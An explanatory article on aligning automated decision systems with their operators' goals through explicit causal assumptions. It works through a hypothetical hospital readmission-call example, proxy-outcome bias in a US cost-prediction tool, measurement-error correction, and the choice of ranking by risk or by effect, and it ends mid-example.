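# Aligning automated decision systems with their operators' goals by stating causal assumptions

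## What automated decision systems optimise, and what a causal specification adds

An automated decision system is software that uses recorded data to choose or recommend an action for each case. The cases may be patients, benefit claimants, loan applicants or defendants, and the software can range from a short list of fixed rules to a neural network. A person may still make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that replace an official's judgment and systems that assist it, even if they only produce a score or summary that the official sees while deciding.

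Automated decision systems are common, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of their mixed record. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven advising scheme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none. In an external validation, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. According to Liu and colleagues, most systems in use are risk models that developers benchmark for predictive accuracy, and no mechanism holds anyone to account for improving outcomes.

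Software can only optimise something a computer can calculate, which is one reason its optimisation target can differ from its operator's goal. The optimisation target is the quantity that a system's training or decision rule maximises or minimises. The operator's goal is the real-world outcome that those who run the system want to improve. In American healthcare, for instance, insurers and providers want to give extra care to the patients with the greatest medical need, but widely deployed tools predict each patient's future costs because billing records contain costs but not medical need. A very ill person who rarely sees a doctor costs little and so ranks low.

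One proposed remedy is a causal specification, a written statement of the decision, the outcome, the quantity to estimate and the causal assumptions that link this quantity to the data, with the reasons for each. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue for it briefly in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, a 2025 Comment in *Nature Computational Science*. Their argument uses a few statistical terms, which are easiest to learn from an example.

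### A hospital with 1,000 calls to make

A hypothetical hospital has just discharged 3,000 patients, and its nurses have time for 1,000 follow-up calls. The patients' recorded features divide them into three groups of 1,000. A patient's chance of readmission within 30 days depends on their group and on whether a nurse calls them.

| Group (X) | Patients | Readmission without a call: average of Y(0) | Readmission with a call: average of Y(1) |
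|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| B | 1,000 | 30% | 18% |
| C | 1,000 | 60% | 57% |

X is the set of recorded features, here only the patient's group. D is the decision, 1 for a call and 0 for no call. Y is the outcome, 1 if the patient returns within 30 days and 0 otherwise. The potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a patient would have with and without a call, whichever actually happens. A man in group B might return to hospital if nobody calls, so Y(0) = 1, but stay at home if a nurse does, so Y(1) = 0.

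The hospital sees only one of the two potential outcomes for each patient, so its files can never contain the table, which shows the true values an analyst would try to estimate. The column without a call gives each group's baseline risk, the probability of a bad outcome if the hospital withholds the intervention. The treatment effect is the average potential outcome with the action minus the average without it. In group B it is 18% minus 30%, or 12 percentage points fewer readmissions.

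Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, considers it unnecessary for this notation to split one outcome into two, because a decision-maker needs only the probability distribution of Y under each available action. For the hospital, both approaches lead to the same table.

A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each case based on its recorded features. "Call everyone in group A" is a policy. Its policy value is the average outcome, or average utility, if everyone were treated as the policy says. A utility function assigns a number to how good or bad each result is for the operator. The simplest one for this hospital would count every readmission as minus one, whoever the patient is. If the nurses call nobody, 100 + 300 + 600 = 1,000 patients return, or 33.3%. If they could call everybody, 840 would return, or 28%, but they can make only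 a third of those calls.

The difficulty with past records is confounders, which are factors that influence both the past decision and the outcome. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Income and education explain the link, because they lead to both more books and more dental care, while the bookshelves themselves have no effect on gums.

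Frailty could play this role in the hospital. Suppose that half of group B is frail. Frail patients have a 45% readmission rate without a call and 27% with one, while the others have rates of 15% and 9%. These average out to the 30% and 18% in the table. Suppose also that last year's nurses called 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the rest. Of the 500 patients they called, 117 came back, or 23.4%. Of the 500 they did not call, 105 came back, or 21%. Comparing these two rates would suggest that calls raise readmission by 2.4 percentage points, when they lower it by 12.

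The 12-point reduction is a causal estimand, an effect or policy value that one wants to know, defined in terms of potential outcomes. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, require an estimand to specify a population, the actions compared, an outcome and a causal contrast, which is the way of comparing the outcomes. For the hospital, these are group B, a call versus no call, readmission within 30 days, and the difference in risk. They warn that a vague question about "association" can produce a very precise number that no clinician or regulator knows how to use.

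The 2.4-point increase is a statistical estimand, a quantity that the distribution of observable data defines and that a model can estimate. Other estimands can be estimated from the same records. Readmission is 18 points lower for called than for uncalled patients among the frail, and 6 points lower among the rest. Averaging the two gives a reduction of 12 points, which is the right answer. Identification is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the causal estimand equals a statistical estimand. Here the proof holds if the files record frailty, nothing else influenced both the nurses' choice and readmission, and some further conditions are met. It fails if the files omit frailty. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* treats identifiability as relative to the available data and the assumptions an analyst is willing to make.

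### The claim and the chain behind it

Kern and colleagues want developers to begin by checking whether identification holds. This requires clearly stating and justifying assumptions about the data-generating process, meaning how the recorded decisions and outcomes came about. They write that doing so can "help align" a system's objectives with the real-world goals it should support. They call the step a "critical prerequisite" for effective and reliable decisions, but concede that on its own it "can not guarantee safe decision-making".

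This is a modest claim. The assumptions have to be justified as well as stated, because a false assumption won't align a system with its operator's goals, however clearly it is written down. The Comment argues from examples and reports no experiment, so it gives no measure of how much stating the assumptions helps. It also grants that systems built without causal reasoning may perform well in certain cases, and suggests treating these as heuristics. Stating the assumptions is therefore a prerequisite only for having good grounds to rely on a system, and a system might do well without it. For example, a hospital whose nurses phoned whoever had looked worst on the ward might prevent many readmissions, but it would have no good reason to expect this beforehand.

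The best argument for stating causal assumptions is that leaving them unstated does not remove them. A developer who trains a risk model on past records and then acts on its scores has already assumed something about how past decisions affected the outcomes. The hospital's frail patients in group B have a 45% risk of returning if nobody calls them. Last year nurses called 80% of them, which cut the risk for those patients to 27%, so only 30.6% of the group returned. A model trained on these records would considerably underestimate the group's risk without a call, because of an assumption nobody had written down.

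The reasoning starts with the decision problem, which consists of the available actions, the potential outcomes they affect, and a utility function that defines the objective. The decision problem determines the causal estimand. Causal assumptions connect the causal estimand to a statistical estimand, and a computer then uses data to calculate a model estimate of the statistical estimand.

For the hospital, the decision problem is how to use 1,000 calls so that as few patients as possible return. The causal estimand is the effect of a call in each group. The statistical estimand is the difference in recorded readmissions between called and uncalled patients of the same group and frailty, averaged over frailty. The model estimate is the value of that difference estimated from last year's files.

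Kern and colleagues hold that estimation is meaningless without identification, because there is then no assurance that the estimated number corresponds to the effect of the decision. Dawid explains why linking the two requires assumptions. The records come from a regime in which someone else chose the treatment, while the decision concerns a regime in which the operator will choose it. Data from the first regime can inform the second only if the analyst can make and justify assumptions about how the two are related.

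### Four places where the target and the goal can part

The chain ends with an estimate, but a system in use goes further: somebody turns the estimate into a policy and releases it. Over the whole distance, the optimised quantity and the operator's goal can come apart at four places:

1. between the operator's goal and the causal estimand
2. between the causal estimand and the statistical estimand
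3. between the statistical estimand and the trained policy
4. between the trained policy and the world after release

Identification directly addresses only the gap between the causal and the statistical estimand. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey of public-sector systems that shares some authors with the Comment, describes five common ways models diverge from policy aims. Only one of them, the influence of past decisions on the data, is mainly a matter of identification. Biased labels and competing objectives arise mostly when someone translates the goal into a measurable outcome. Population shifts and the behaviour of the people who use the recommendations matter most after release.

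The first issue is how the goal is translated into a measured outcome. The hospital presumably wants its patients to recover well at home, and it has chosen to count readmissions within 30 days. Havranek, Bosancic and colleagues (2026), in *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding*, point out that official rates of unplanned readmission do not separate the returns a hospital could have prevented from those it could not. Worse, a call that talked a sick patient out of coming back would count as a success. A flawless proof about readmissions would not reveal the problem, because the proof takes readmission as the outcome. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, use the term "target substitution" for cases where a question that is easier to compute quietly replaces the difficult one that somebody asked.

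In *A causal roadmap for generating high-quality real-world evidence*, Dang, Gruber and colleagues (2023) call the difference between the true values of the causal and statistical estimands the "causal gap". More data of the same kind will not close it. Sosa and Betancourt prove that if two possible states of the world produce identical data but different answers, no method can reliably find the right answer in both, whatever the sample size or computing power. If the hospital's files omit frailty, ten times as many files will only make the misleading 2.4-point estimate more precise.

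The same problem affects newer decision systems. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) considers a router, software that sends each user's query to one of several language models. If past routing sent the harder queries to the larger model, the logs can make that model look worse than it is. In another example, an automated judge favours long answers and no unbiased human ratings exist to correct it. Collecting more judged answers then makes the estimate of what users gain more precise but leaves it biased.

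Identification shows that the causal gap is zero if the assumptions about the world hold, but it does not show that they hold. Dang and colleagues say that nobody can be certain of the size of the gap in studies that use routine records, or even for many questions that researchers study in traditional randomised trials.

Even if the assumptions hold, the hospital still has to estimate a well-defined quantity and turn it into a working policy using a limited number of records. In group C, a call lowers readmission by 3 percentage points. With 50 called and 50 uncalled patients to compare, and no confounding, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. A larger sample would solve this problem, but Dang and colleagues stress that it would not reduce the bias from a model with the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curved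 relationship.

Releasing a system brings problems that none of the earlier work rules out. Sosa and Betancourt point out that performance on validation data does not generally indicate performance in use, unless one can defend an assumption about how the two settings are related. The system may also change the setting, an effect called performativity that Kern and colleagues list among the open challenges. In their example, software times traffic signals to reduce congestion, and drivers notice, choose other routes, and create traffic patterns the designers did not anticipate.

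People may also not follow the advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which researchers randomised which employment caseworkers had access to a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker. The tool based its suggestions on estimated treatment effects, much as it would under a causal specification, but the caseworkers largely ignored them.

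## Writing down the decision, the outcome and its value

A causal specification begins with the available actions, the population, the outcome, the time horizon and the utility. The operator has to supply all five, because no dataset contains them.

| Entry | The hospital's first draft |
|---|---|
| Actions | A nurse's call or no call, with at most 1,000 calls |
| Population | The 3,000 patients just discharged |
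| Outcome | Readmission to this hospital |
| Time horizon | 30 days after discharge |
| Utility | Minus one for each readmission |

A careful reader will find problems in this draft before doing any statistics. A patient who dies at home on the tenth day has no readmission, so she scores zero, the same as a patient who recovers. Someone who returns on day 31 also scores zero. The hospital can fix these problems by counting deaths and lengthening the horizon.

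Counting only readmissions to "this hospital" causes more trouble. Suppose the nurses advise patients in group B to go to their nearest emergency department if they feel unwell, and for many of them that is at another hospital. Calling all of group B reduces recorded readmissions by 120, compared with 30 for group C and 10 for group A, so B looks best. But if another hospital admitted 100 of those 120 patients instead, the calls prevented only 20 readmissions. Calling group C prevents 30, assuming its patients always return to the hospital that discharged them, so C is the better choice.

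This mistake can occur even when every causal assumption about the recorded outcome is true. Calls do reduce recorded readmissions in group B by 12 points, and the hospital would still find that reduction if it ran a flawless randomised trial.

### Predicting cost instead of medical need

Readmission to one particular hospital is a proxy outcome, a recorded variable that stands in for the outcome the operator cares about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a real proxy in an American tool that predicts patients' costs. Health systems used the tool to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex conditions more attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments.

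The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and could see the software's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The disparity in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic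 illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including barriers to care caused by poverty, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

To see how much this mattered, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Above the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures need by counting chronic illnesses, which is itself a proxy, so the exact figure depends on that choice.

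They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, one each to predict total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have had little reason to avoid using cost as the outcome.

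Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

There was some reason to predict cost, since the programme was meant partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools. Whether cost is a bad label depends on the operator's goal, which is a good reason to write that goal down first. The manufacturer seems to have accepted that its goal should include health. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on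 a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and this reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

### Separating the wanted outcome from the recorded one

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) draw a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has separate variables for Y\*, the outcome that decision-makers care about, and Y, the recorded proxy. Nobody observes Y\* directly. In a medical setting, Y\* might be medical need and Y might be cost. The recorded features X and the unrecorded context Z, such as what a social worker hears on the phone, both influence the decision D. In many real systems, D then influences both Y\* and Y. For instance, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can improve her health and raise her costs.

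From this diagram they derive five sources of bias.

| Source of bias | How it arises | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Y differs systematically from Y\* | The files miss admissions elsewhere |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcomes | Last year's calls kept some patients from returning |
| Selective labels | The records show only the outcome of the action taken | Nobody knows how a called patient would have fared without the call |
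| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on features of the case | Nurses called more of the frail patients |
| Confounding | Something unmeasured influenced both the decision and the outcome | Frailty, if the files omit it |

Identification deals with the last four sources, which arise only when the decision affects the outcome. Measurement error can also occur without such an effect, for example when software that labels online comments as toxic has learned from poor human ratings.

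Guerdan and colleagues propose building two models to make the step from Y to Y\* explicit. A measurement model constructs a stand-in for Y\* from recorded information, and a prediction model then learns to predict the stand-in. Developers can check the prediction model against data held back from training, but they can't check the measurement model this way because no dataset contains Y\*. Every predictive system has a measurement model, even if its developers never mention it. Five of the published methods the paper classifies assume that Y equals Y\*. High accuracy then shows only that the software predicts the stand-in well, whether the stand-in is a hospital bill or, in systems that learn from human feedback, a rating.

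One indirect way to check a proxy is to train a model on it and see how well the model predicts other plausible measures of the same goal. The American cost model would have done reasonably well on this check, judging by its average accuracy. The problem appeared only when Obermeyer's team compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score, so the check should also cover any groups for whom the proxy might work differently.

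An easier check is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work by Chouldechova and others. People imagine software that predicts the proxy perfectly, then ask what concerns would remain. A perfect forecast of returns to the hospital's own wards would still miss patients who went to another hospital or died at home. Staff might also find ways to game the number once they are judged by it. The test takes almost no time or money, but it can only uncover problems that somebody in the room thinks of.

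### Correcting for errors in the record

If an analyst knows how often the record is wrong, it may be possible to undo the errors. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, develop a method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It uses two error rates. The false positive rate α is the share of cases without the true outcome that the record wrongly counts as having it. The false negative rate β is the share of cases with the true outcome that the record misses. If p is the true risk under some action and r is the recorded risk, then

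r = (1 − β) × p + α × (1 − p)

The first term counts the true cases that the record catches, and the second counts the false alarms. Solving for the true risk gives

p = (r − α) / (1 − α − β)

as long as α and β add up to less than 1.

The analyst needs both error rates for each action, because an action can change what gets recorded as well as what happens. In the paper's example, a patient who is not enrolled in a care programme has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. If she had been enrolled, she would have avoided the heart attack but been mistakenly diagnosed with one.

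The hospital's error also depends on the action. Suppose its files are complete for patients in group B whom nobody calls, so the true and recorded readmission rates are both 30%. If the nurses call all 1,000, then 280 are readmitted somewhere but the files show only 180. The false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 100/280, or about 36%. The formula corrects the recorded 18% to 28%, so the true reduction is 2 percentage points, or 20 patients.

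Correcting everybody's figures with a single error rate would make the estimate worse. If a trial called half of group B at random, the files would be missing 50 of 290 true readmissions, a false negative rate of about 17%. Correcting both halves with this rate would raise the 30% to 36.25% and the 18% to 21.75%. The apparent effect of a call would grow to 14.5 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 12.

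Real error rates can differ this much too. Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed the audit of the cost-predicting tool, treating high cost as a sign of high medical need. Among patients outside the care programme, the false positive rate was 37% and the false negative rate 39%. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 64% and 13%. Guerdan and colleagues attribute the difference to closer supervision leading to more spending. Some of the difference could also come from how patients entered the programme, since the hospital used predicted cost to find them.

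An analyst who doesn't know the error rates can sometimes work them out from what the paper calls anchor assumptions. Each action has two unknown error rates, so two suitable facts are enough. For example, if some kind of patient has no true risk, any risk recorded for them must come from false positives. Any recorded risk below 100% must come from false negatives if the patients are certain to have the outcome. The analyst could also use the average true risk, perhaps from an outside study. The hospital could reasonably assume that its files never record an admission that didn't happen, which sets α to zero. It could then survey a sample of called patients and find that 28% had returned to some hospital, which would let it calculate β.

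The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for all patients who receive the same action, that there are no unrecorded confounders, and that each kind of patient had some chance of receiving either action. The first assumption is doubtful here because the files will miss more admissions among patients who live close to another hospital.

In the paper's simulations, which used 60,000 artificial cases and five combinations of error rates, a model trained on the true outcomes was right about 77% of the time. The corrected method was right 73% to 75% of the time when given the error rates, but only 65% to 69% when it had to estimate them. Models that did not account for the effect of past treatment reached about 61%, even when trained on error-free outcomes. Models that accounted for treatment but not measurement error ranged from 51% to 75%. They did best when false positives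 and false negatives were equally common, because such errors do not change which outcome is more likely. These errors still shrink estimated effects, so if both rates were 20% for both actions, a true reduction of 10 percentage points would look like 6.

### Goals that lie years away

Operators often can't wait for the outcome they want, but they can use a surrogate outcome, which is a proxy they can measure earlier. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues report that the blood pressure of Black patients was 5.7 mmHg higher than that of White patients with the same score. They use clinical trials and long-running studies to translate this gap into a 7.6% difference in mortality.

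Suppose the hospital cares about survival after a year but has only 30 days of data on its calls. In older records from group B, 95% of patients without an early readmission survived the year, compared with 80% of those with one. A call reduces recorded readmissions by 12 percentage points, and each avoided readmission seems to add 15 points to a patient's chance of survival. Multiplying the two gives a predicted gain of 1.8 points, or 18 lives per 1,000 patients.

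The calculation requires that, among patients with the same recorded features and the same surrogate outcome, the call makes no further difference to survival. Formally, survival is independent of D given X and the surrogate. The past relationship between readmission and survival must also hold for today's patients. A strong correlation is not enough, because readmission could predict death very well even if preventing readmissions saved nobody.

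The assumption can fail in many ways. If the nurse reminds a patient to take his heart medication, the call might save his life without affecting whether he returns in the first month, and the prediction would be too low. If calls mostly prevent the milder readmissions, the patients who come back despite a call will be sicker than those who used to come back, and fewer than 80% of them will survive. And if 100 of the 120 patients were really in another hospital, the calculation would treat 100 seriously ill people as if they had stayed well. Calls would then prevent only 20 readmissions, and the predicted gain would fall from 18 lives to 3.

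The hospital can't test the assumption with 30 days of data. It would need to follow some called and uncalled patients for the full year, and even then the result might not apply to a different kind of call.

### Helping the worst-off or those who gain most

Even with a perfectly measured outcome, the operator must decide whether everyone's outcome counts equally. In the hospital's original table, group C is the worst off, but group B gains four times as much from calls. A hospital that accepted these numbers as correct should prefer C only if it considers a readmission in group C more than four times as bad as one in group B, a judgment it can't derive from patient records.

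Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, measured a conflict of this kind in a cash transfer programme in rural Kenya. They had data on 4,749 eligible households from an experiment that varied when the transfers began and when researchers measured the results. They used a generalised random forest, a machine learning method, to predict from each household's initial characteristics how much it would consume without a transfer and how much a transfer would add. Both predictions were averages over time, because a planner who chooses recipients once should still care how they fare later.

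The researchers then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption to the half with the largest predicted gains. Some households were in both. Consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorest half, but the effect of a transfer on consumption was 64% larger in the half that gained most. Household size was the best predictor of both consumption and gains, as larger households gained more from the money and were also better off without it.

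The formula for social welfare adds up W(Y(0) + T × Δ) over all households. Y(0) is a household's consumption without a transfer, Δ is the effect of the transfer, and T is 1 for recipients and 0 for everyone else. W converts consumption into welfare. If W is a straight line, the planner should choose the households with the largest gains. If W flattens out as consumption rises, a given gain counts for more in a poorer household. Suppose a transfer would raise one household's consumption from 100 to 130 and another's from 200 to 250. The planner should choose the second household if W is a straight line, because it gains 50 rather than 30, but the first if W is a logarithm, because its consumption rises by 30% rather than 25%.

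The 2022 working paper concluded that choosing households only by deprivation was generally unattractive, even for a planner with highly redistributive preferences. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) make an exception for planners whose preferences are "extremely redistributive". Planners can use the study to see what they would give up under each position in this programme, but they still have to choose the shape of W.

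The choice of outcome also affected how large the conflict appeared. On an index of food security, more deprived households seemed to gain more from the transfers. Haushofer and colleagues think this is misleading, because the index behaved like a measure of food per person, while every household received the same amount of money regardless of size. The conflict reappeared when they looked at each household's total food consumption.

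Better measurement can remove a conflict between the principles. In the hospital, the true gains are 20 readmissions for group B and 30 for group C. The worst-off group, C, therefore also gains the most, and calling C is the right choice under both principles.

### Harm and forgone benefit

A call might also do harm. A nurse could worry a patient who would have been fine at home, causing him to return to hospital. The operator has to decide whether this is worse than not calling a patient whose readmission a call would have prevented. Many people would say it is, because doctors have a special duty not to injure their patients. Others would say the two are equally bad, because the patient is just as ill in either case.

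Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, divide patients into four groups according to both of their potential outcomes. Treatment changes the outcome of the "helped" for the better and of the "harmed" for the worse. It makes no difference to the "safe", who do well either way, or to the "doomed", who do badly either way. The average benefit of treatment equals the share helped minus the share harmed. For the recorded readmissions in group B this difference is 12 points, but many combinations of helped and harmed patients would produce it. These are the two extremes:

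| Group B | Helped | Harmed | Doomed | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls harm nobody | 12% | 0% | 18% | 70% |
| Calls harm as many as possible | 30% | 18% | 0% | 52% |

The helped and the doomed return if nobody calls, and they add up to 30% in both rows. The harmed and the doomed return if a nurse calls, and they add up to 18% in both rows. A randomised trial can show only these two totals, because each patient either gets a call or doesn't. The two cases would therefore produce identical data however many patients took part.

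If helping a patient counts as plus one and harming a patient as minus one, the distinction has no practical importance, because calling 100 patients scores plus 12 in both cases. If the hospital counts harm double, the score is still plus 12 when calls harm nobody, but it is 30 minus 36, or minus 6, when they harm as many patients as possible. The hospital should then call group B in the first case but not in the second, and no trial could show which case holds. In general, a trial can identify average utility only if the utility is a sum of one term that depends on Y(0) and another that depends on Y(1). A utility that gives extra weight to harm can't be written as such a sum.

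The hospital could settle the matter by assuming that calls never harm anyone. A trial could refute this assumption by finding a group whose readmissions rose, but could not confirm it. Even if group B were split by frailty, the share harmed could still be anything from 0% to 18%.

Another option is to avoid utilities that depend on both potential outcomes of the same person, as Dawid's approach to causality does from the start. Plecko and Bareinboim take a similar view of fairness. In their invented example, surgery benefits men and women equally when their cancer is equally severe, but the men tend to have more severe cancer. Surgeons who operate on everyone above a fixed severity treat seven-eighths of the men whom surgery would save but only half of such women. The surgeons cannot tell which patients surgery would save, so although this difference looks unfair, Plecko and Bareinboim instead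 require equal treatment for people with the same estimated benefit.

An operator who believes that harm matters more may want to keep the distinction even though it is hard to measure. The hospital can still calculate how much harm would change its decision. If harm counts double, each extra patient harmed per 100 lowers the score by one, so calling group B is better than calling nobody as long as calls harm fewer than 12 patients in 100. The nurses may have good reasons, from talking to their patients, to believe that calls harm fewer than that, even though a trial couldn't prove it.

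## Choosing what to score: risk or effect

The hospital can call only a third of its patients, so it needs a score to rank them, which could be either baseline risk or the treatment effect of a call. Suppose the hospital now counts admissions everywhere, and the complete records confirm the original table. In that table, a call lowers readmission by 1 percentage point in group A, 12 in group B and 3 in group C.

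| Who gets the 1,000 calls | Readmissions prevented | Patients who still return |
|---|---|---|
| Group C, with the highest baseline risk | 30 | 970 |
| Group B, with the largest effect | 120 | 880 |
| 1,000 patients drawn at random | about 53 | about 947 |

Choosing patients at random selects about 333 from each group and prevents about 3, 40 and 10 readmissions, respectively. Ranking by baseline risk therefore does worse than choosing at random, even though the hospital knows every group's risk exactly.

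The formula for the policy value explains why:

share readmitted = average of Y(0) − average of π(X) × (Y(0) − Y(1))

Here π(X) is 1 for patients whom the policy calls and 0 for everyone else. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is largest when the calls go to the patients with the largest effects, so an operator who wants as few readmissions as possible should rank by effect. (An operator who wants to help the worst-off first, however little they gain, has a different goal.)

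Baseline risk still matters because it limits how large the effect can be. Calls to group A can't prevent more than 100 readmissions, since only 100 of its patients would return without the calls. This may be why risk seems a natural score. Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, find that many programmes implicitly assume that the riskiest patients benefit most. They object that a predicted risk of 60% doesn't show what the risk would be with help. They also point out that most readmissions come from low-risk patients, whom these programmes leave out.

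### Baseline risk and recorded risk

Liu and colleagues find that developers more often predict the recorded outcome from the recorded features, without modelling which action each person received, than estimate baseline risk. Such predictions estimate the average of Y given X, whereas baseline risk is the average of Y(0) given X. The two differ whenever past help changed outcomes.

If the nurses had always called everyone in group B, the records would show its risk as 18%, not 30%. Suppose the hospital then decided to call only patients with a predicted risk above 25%. The nurses would stop calling group B, and 120 more of its patients would return. A model trained on the new records would put the group's risk at 30%, and the nurses would start calling again.

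Old records can also make the risk look too high. Liu and colleagues cite work by Koepke and Robinson on "zombie predictions" in American criminal justice, where a model trained before a reform overestimates the risk people pose after it. Bail reforms and services for defendants awaiting trial can lower the number of rearrests, and a model trained only on earlier cases will not account for this.

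Baseline risk is therefore a causal estimand too, and the hospital still needs causal assumptions to estimate it. This is easiest when the records come from before anyone intervened. Otherwise the developer has to estimate what would have happened to the people who received help if they hadn't received it.

### When a prediction is enough

Sometimes an operator needs only a prediction. Liu and colleagues borrow an example from *Prediction Policy Problems*, a 2015 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a person decides whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect the rain, and everyone knows what it does for the person under it. If getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, and the umbrella always keeps its owner dry, it is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 10%.

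Past data are also easy to use in this case. It would have rained on the same days whatever anyone carried, so one weather record is enough to work out how both choices would have turned out. This works because the decision does not change the predicted outcome, and the decision-maker already knows how good each action is with or without that outcome.

Prediction can also be enough when the decision changes the outcome, as long as its effect is a known function of baseline risk. For example, a judge may have to decide whether to jail a defendant until trial. Jail almost rules out new crimes in the community, so Y(1) is close to zero and the effect is about as large as the baseline risk. Predicted risk then measures how much crime jailing the defendant would prevent, but not whether that justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted.

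American courts use the same risk scores for supervised release, which can mean electronic monitoring or required meetings with a counsellor. Here nobody knows in advance what effect supervision will have. Supportive services may help some people attend court, while closer surveillance may catch more people breaking the conditions of their release.

For a time, Cook County recommended supervision to judges when a defendant's predicted risk passed a threshold. Liu and colleagues estimate from the county's data that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for defendants at higher risk, which supports the county's rule. But the reductions were larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others, so risk predicted the effect of supervision better within a racial group than across groups. Liu and colleagues consider their analysis too limited to support a firm policy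 recommendation.

Another example is a Los Angeles County programme that predicts who will become homeless and offers them money. If the money nearly always prevents homelessness, the people at greatest risk also gain the most, so the county only needs to predict risk. But if the money helps some people and not others with the same risk, the county can't tell from risk alone who would benefit, as in the hospital example.

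If a call removed a fifth of every patient's risk, the effect would rise steadily with risk, and ranking patients by risk or by effect would give the same order. In the hospital the two rankings differ, because a call removes 10% of the risk in group A, 40% in B and 5% in C. The effect can also depend on risk in a less simple way. Suppose a treatment halves everyone's odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It would lower a risk of 10% by about 5 points, a risk of 50% by 17 points and a risk of 90% by 8 points. An operator who knew this could still choose whom to treat from predicted risk alone, but would start with people at medium risk.

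Kern and colleagues recognise both kinds of exception. They write that rules based on predictions typically assume either that the decision doesn't affect the outcome or that its effect is known for each level of baseline risk. Their example is hospital discharge, where predictive associations may be enough because keeping a patient in or sending her home typically doesn't affect the underlying disease.

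Whether the example works depends on which outcome the doctor predicts. The doctor might predict whether a virus will clear by Friday, which a hospital bed may not affect. But the doctor would also have to know how much worse it is to be ill at home than on the ward. If nurses on the ward would notice a relapse and treat it in time, staying there improves the patient's chance of survival, even if it doesn't change the disease. A longer stay can also do harm, for instance if the patient catches an infection from someone in the next bed.

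For readmission, the umbrella argument fails because patients who are still in hospital can't be readmitted. The hospital could instead rely on a known relationship between risk and the benefit of an extra day, but someone would first have to measure it. Kern and colleagues say that developers should state the assumption even in this case, since there may be feedback that nobody has noticed. Their example supports this advice better than it supports the claim that a prediction is enough.

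### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Monitoring after release may not reveal a badly chosen score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients, and experts advise it to treat fewer because of the side effects. It decides to reserve the therapy for patients with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows.

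Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. In the paper's formal version, slow-growing tumours don't respond at all, so radiotherapy doesn't help any of the patients the centre still treats.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group live for six months. Without it, only 20 of the fast group live that long. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months.

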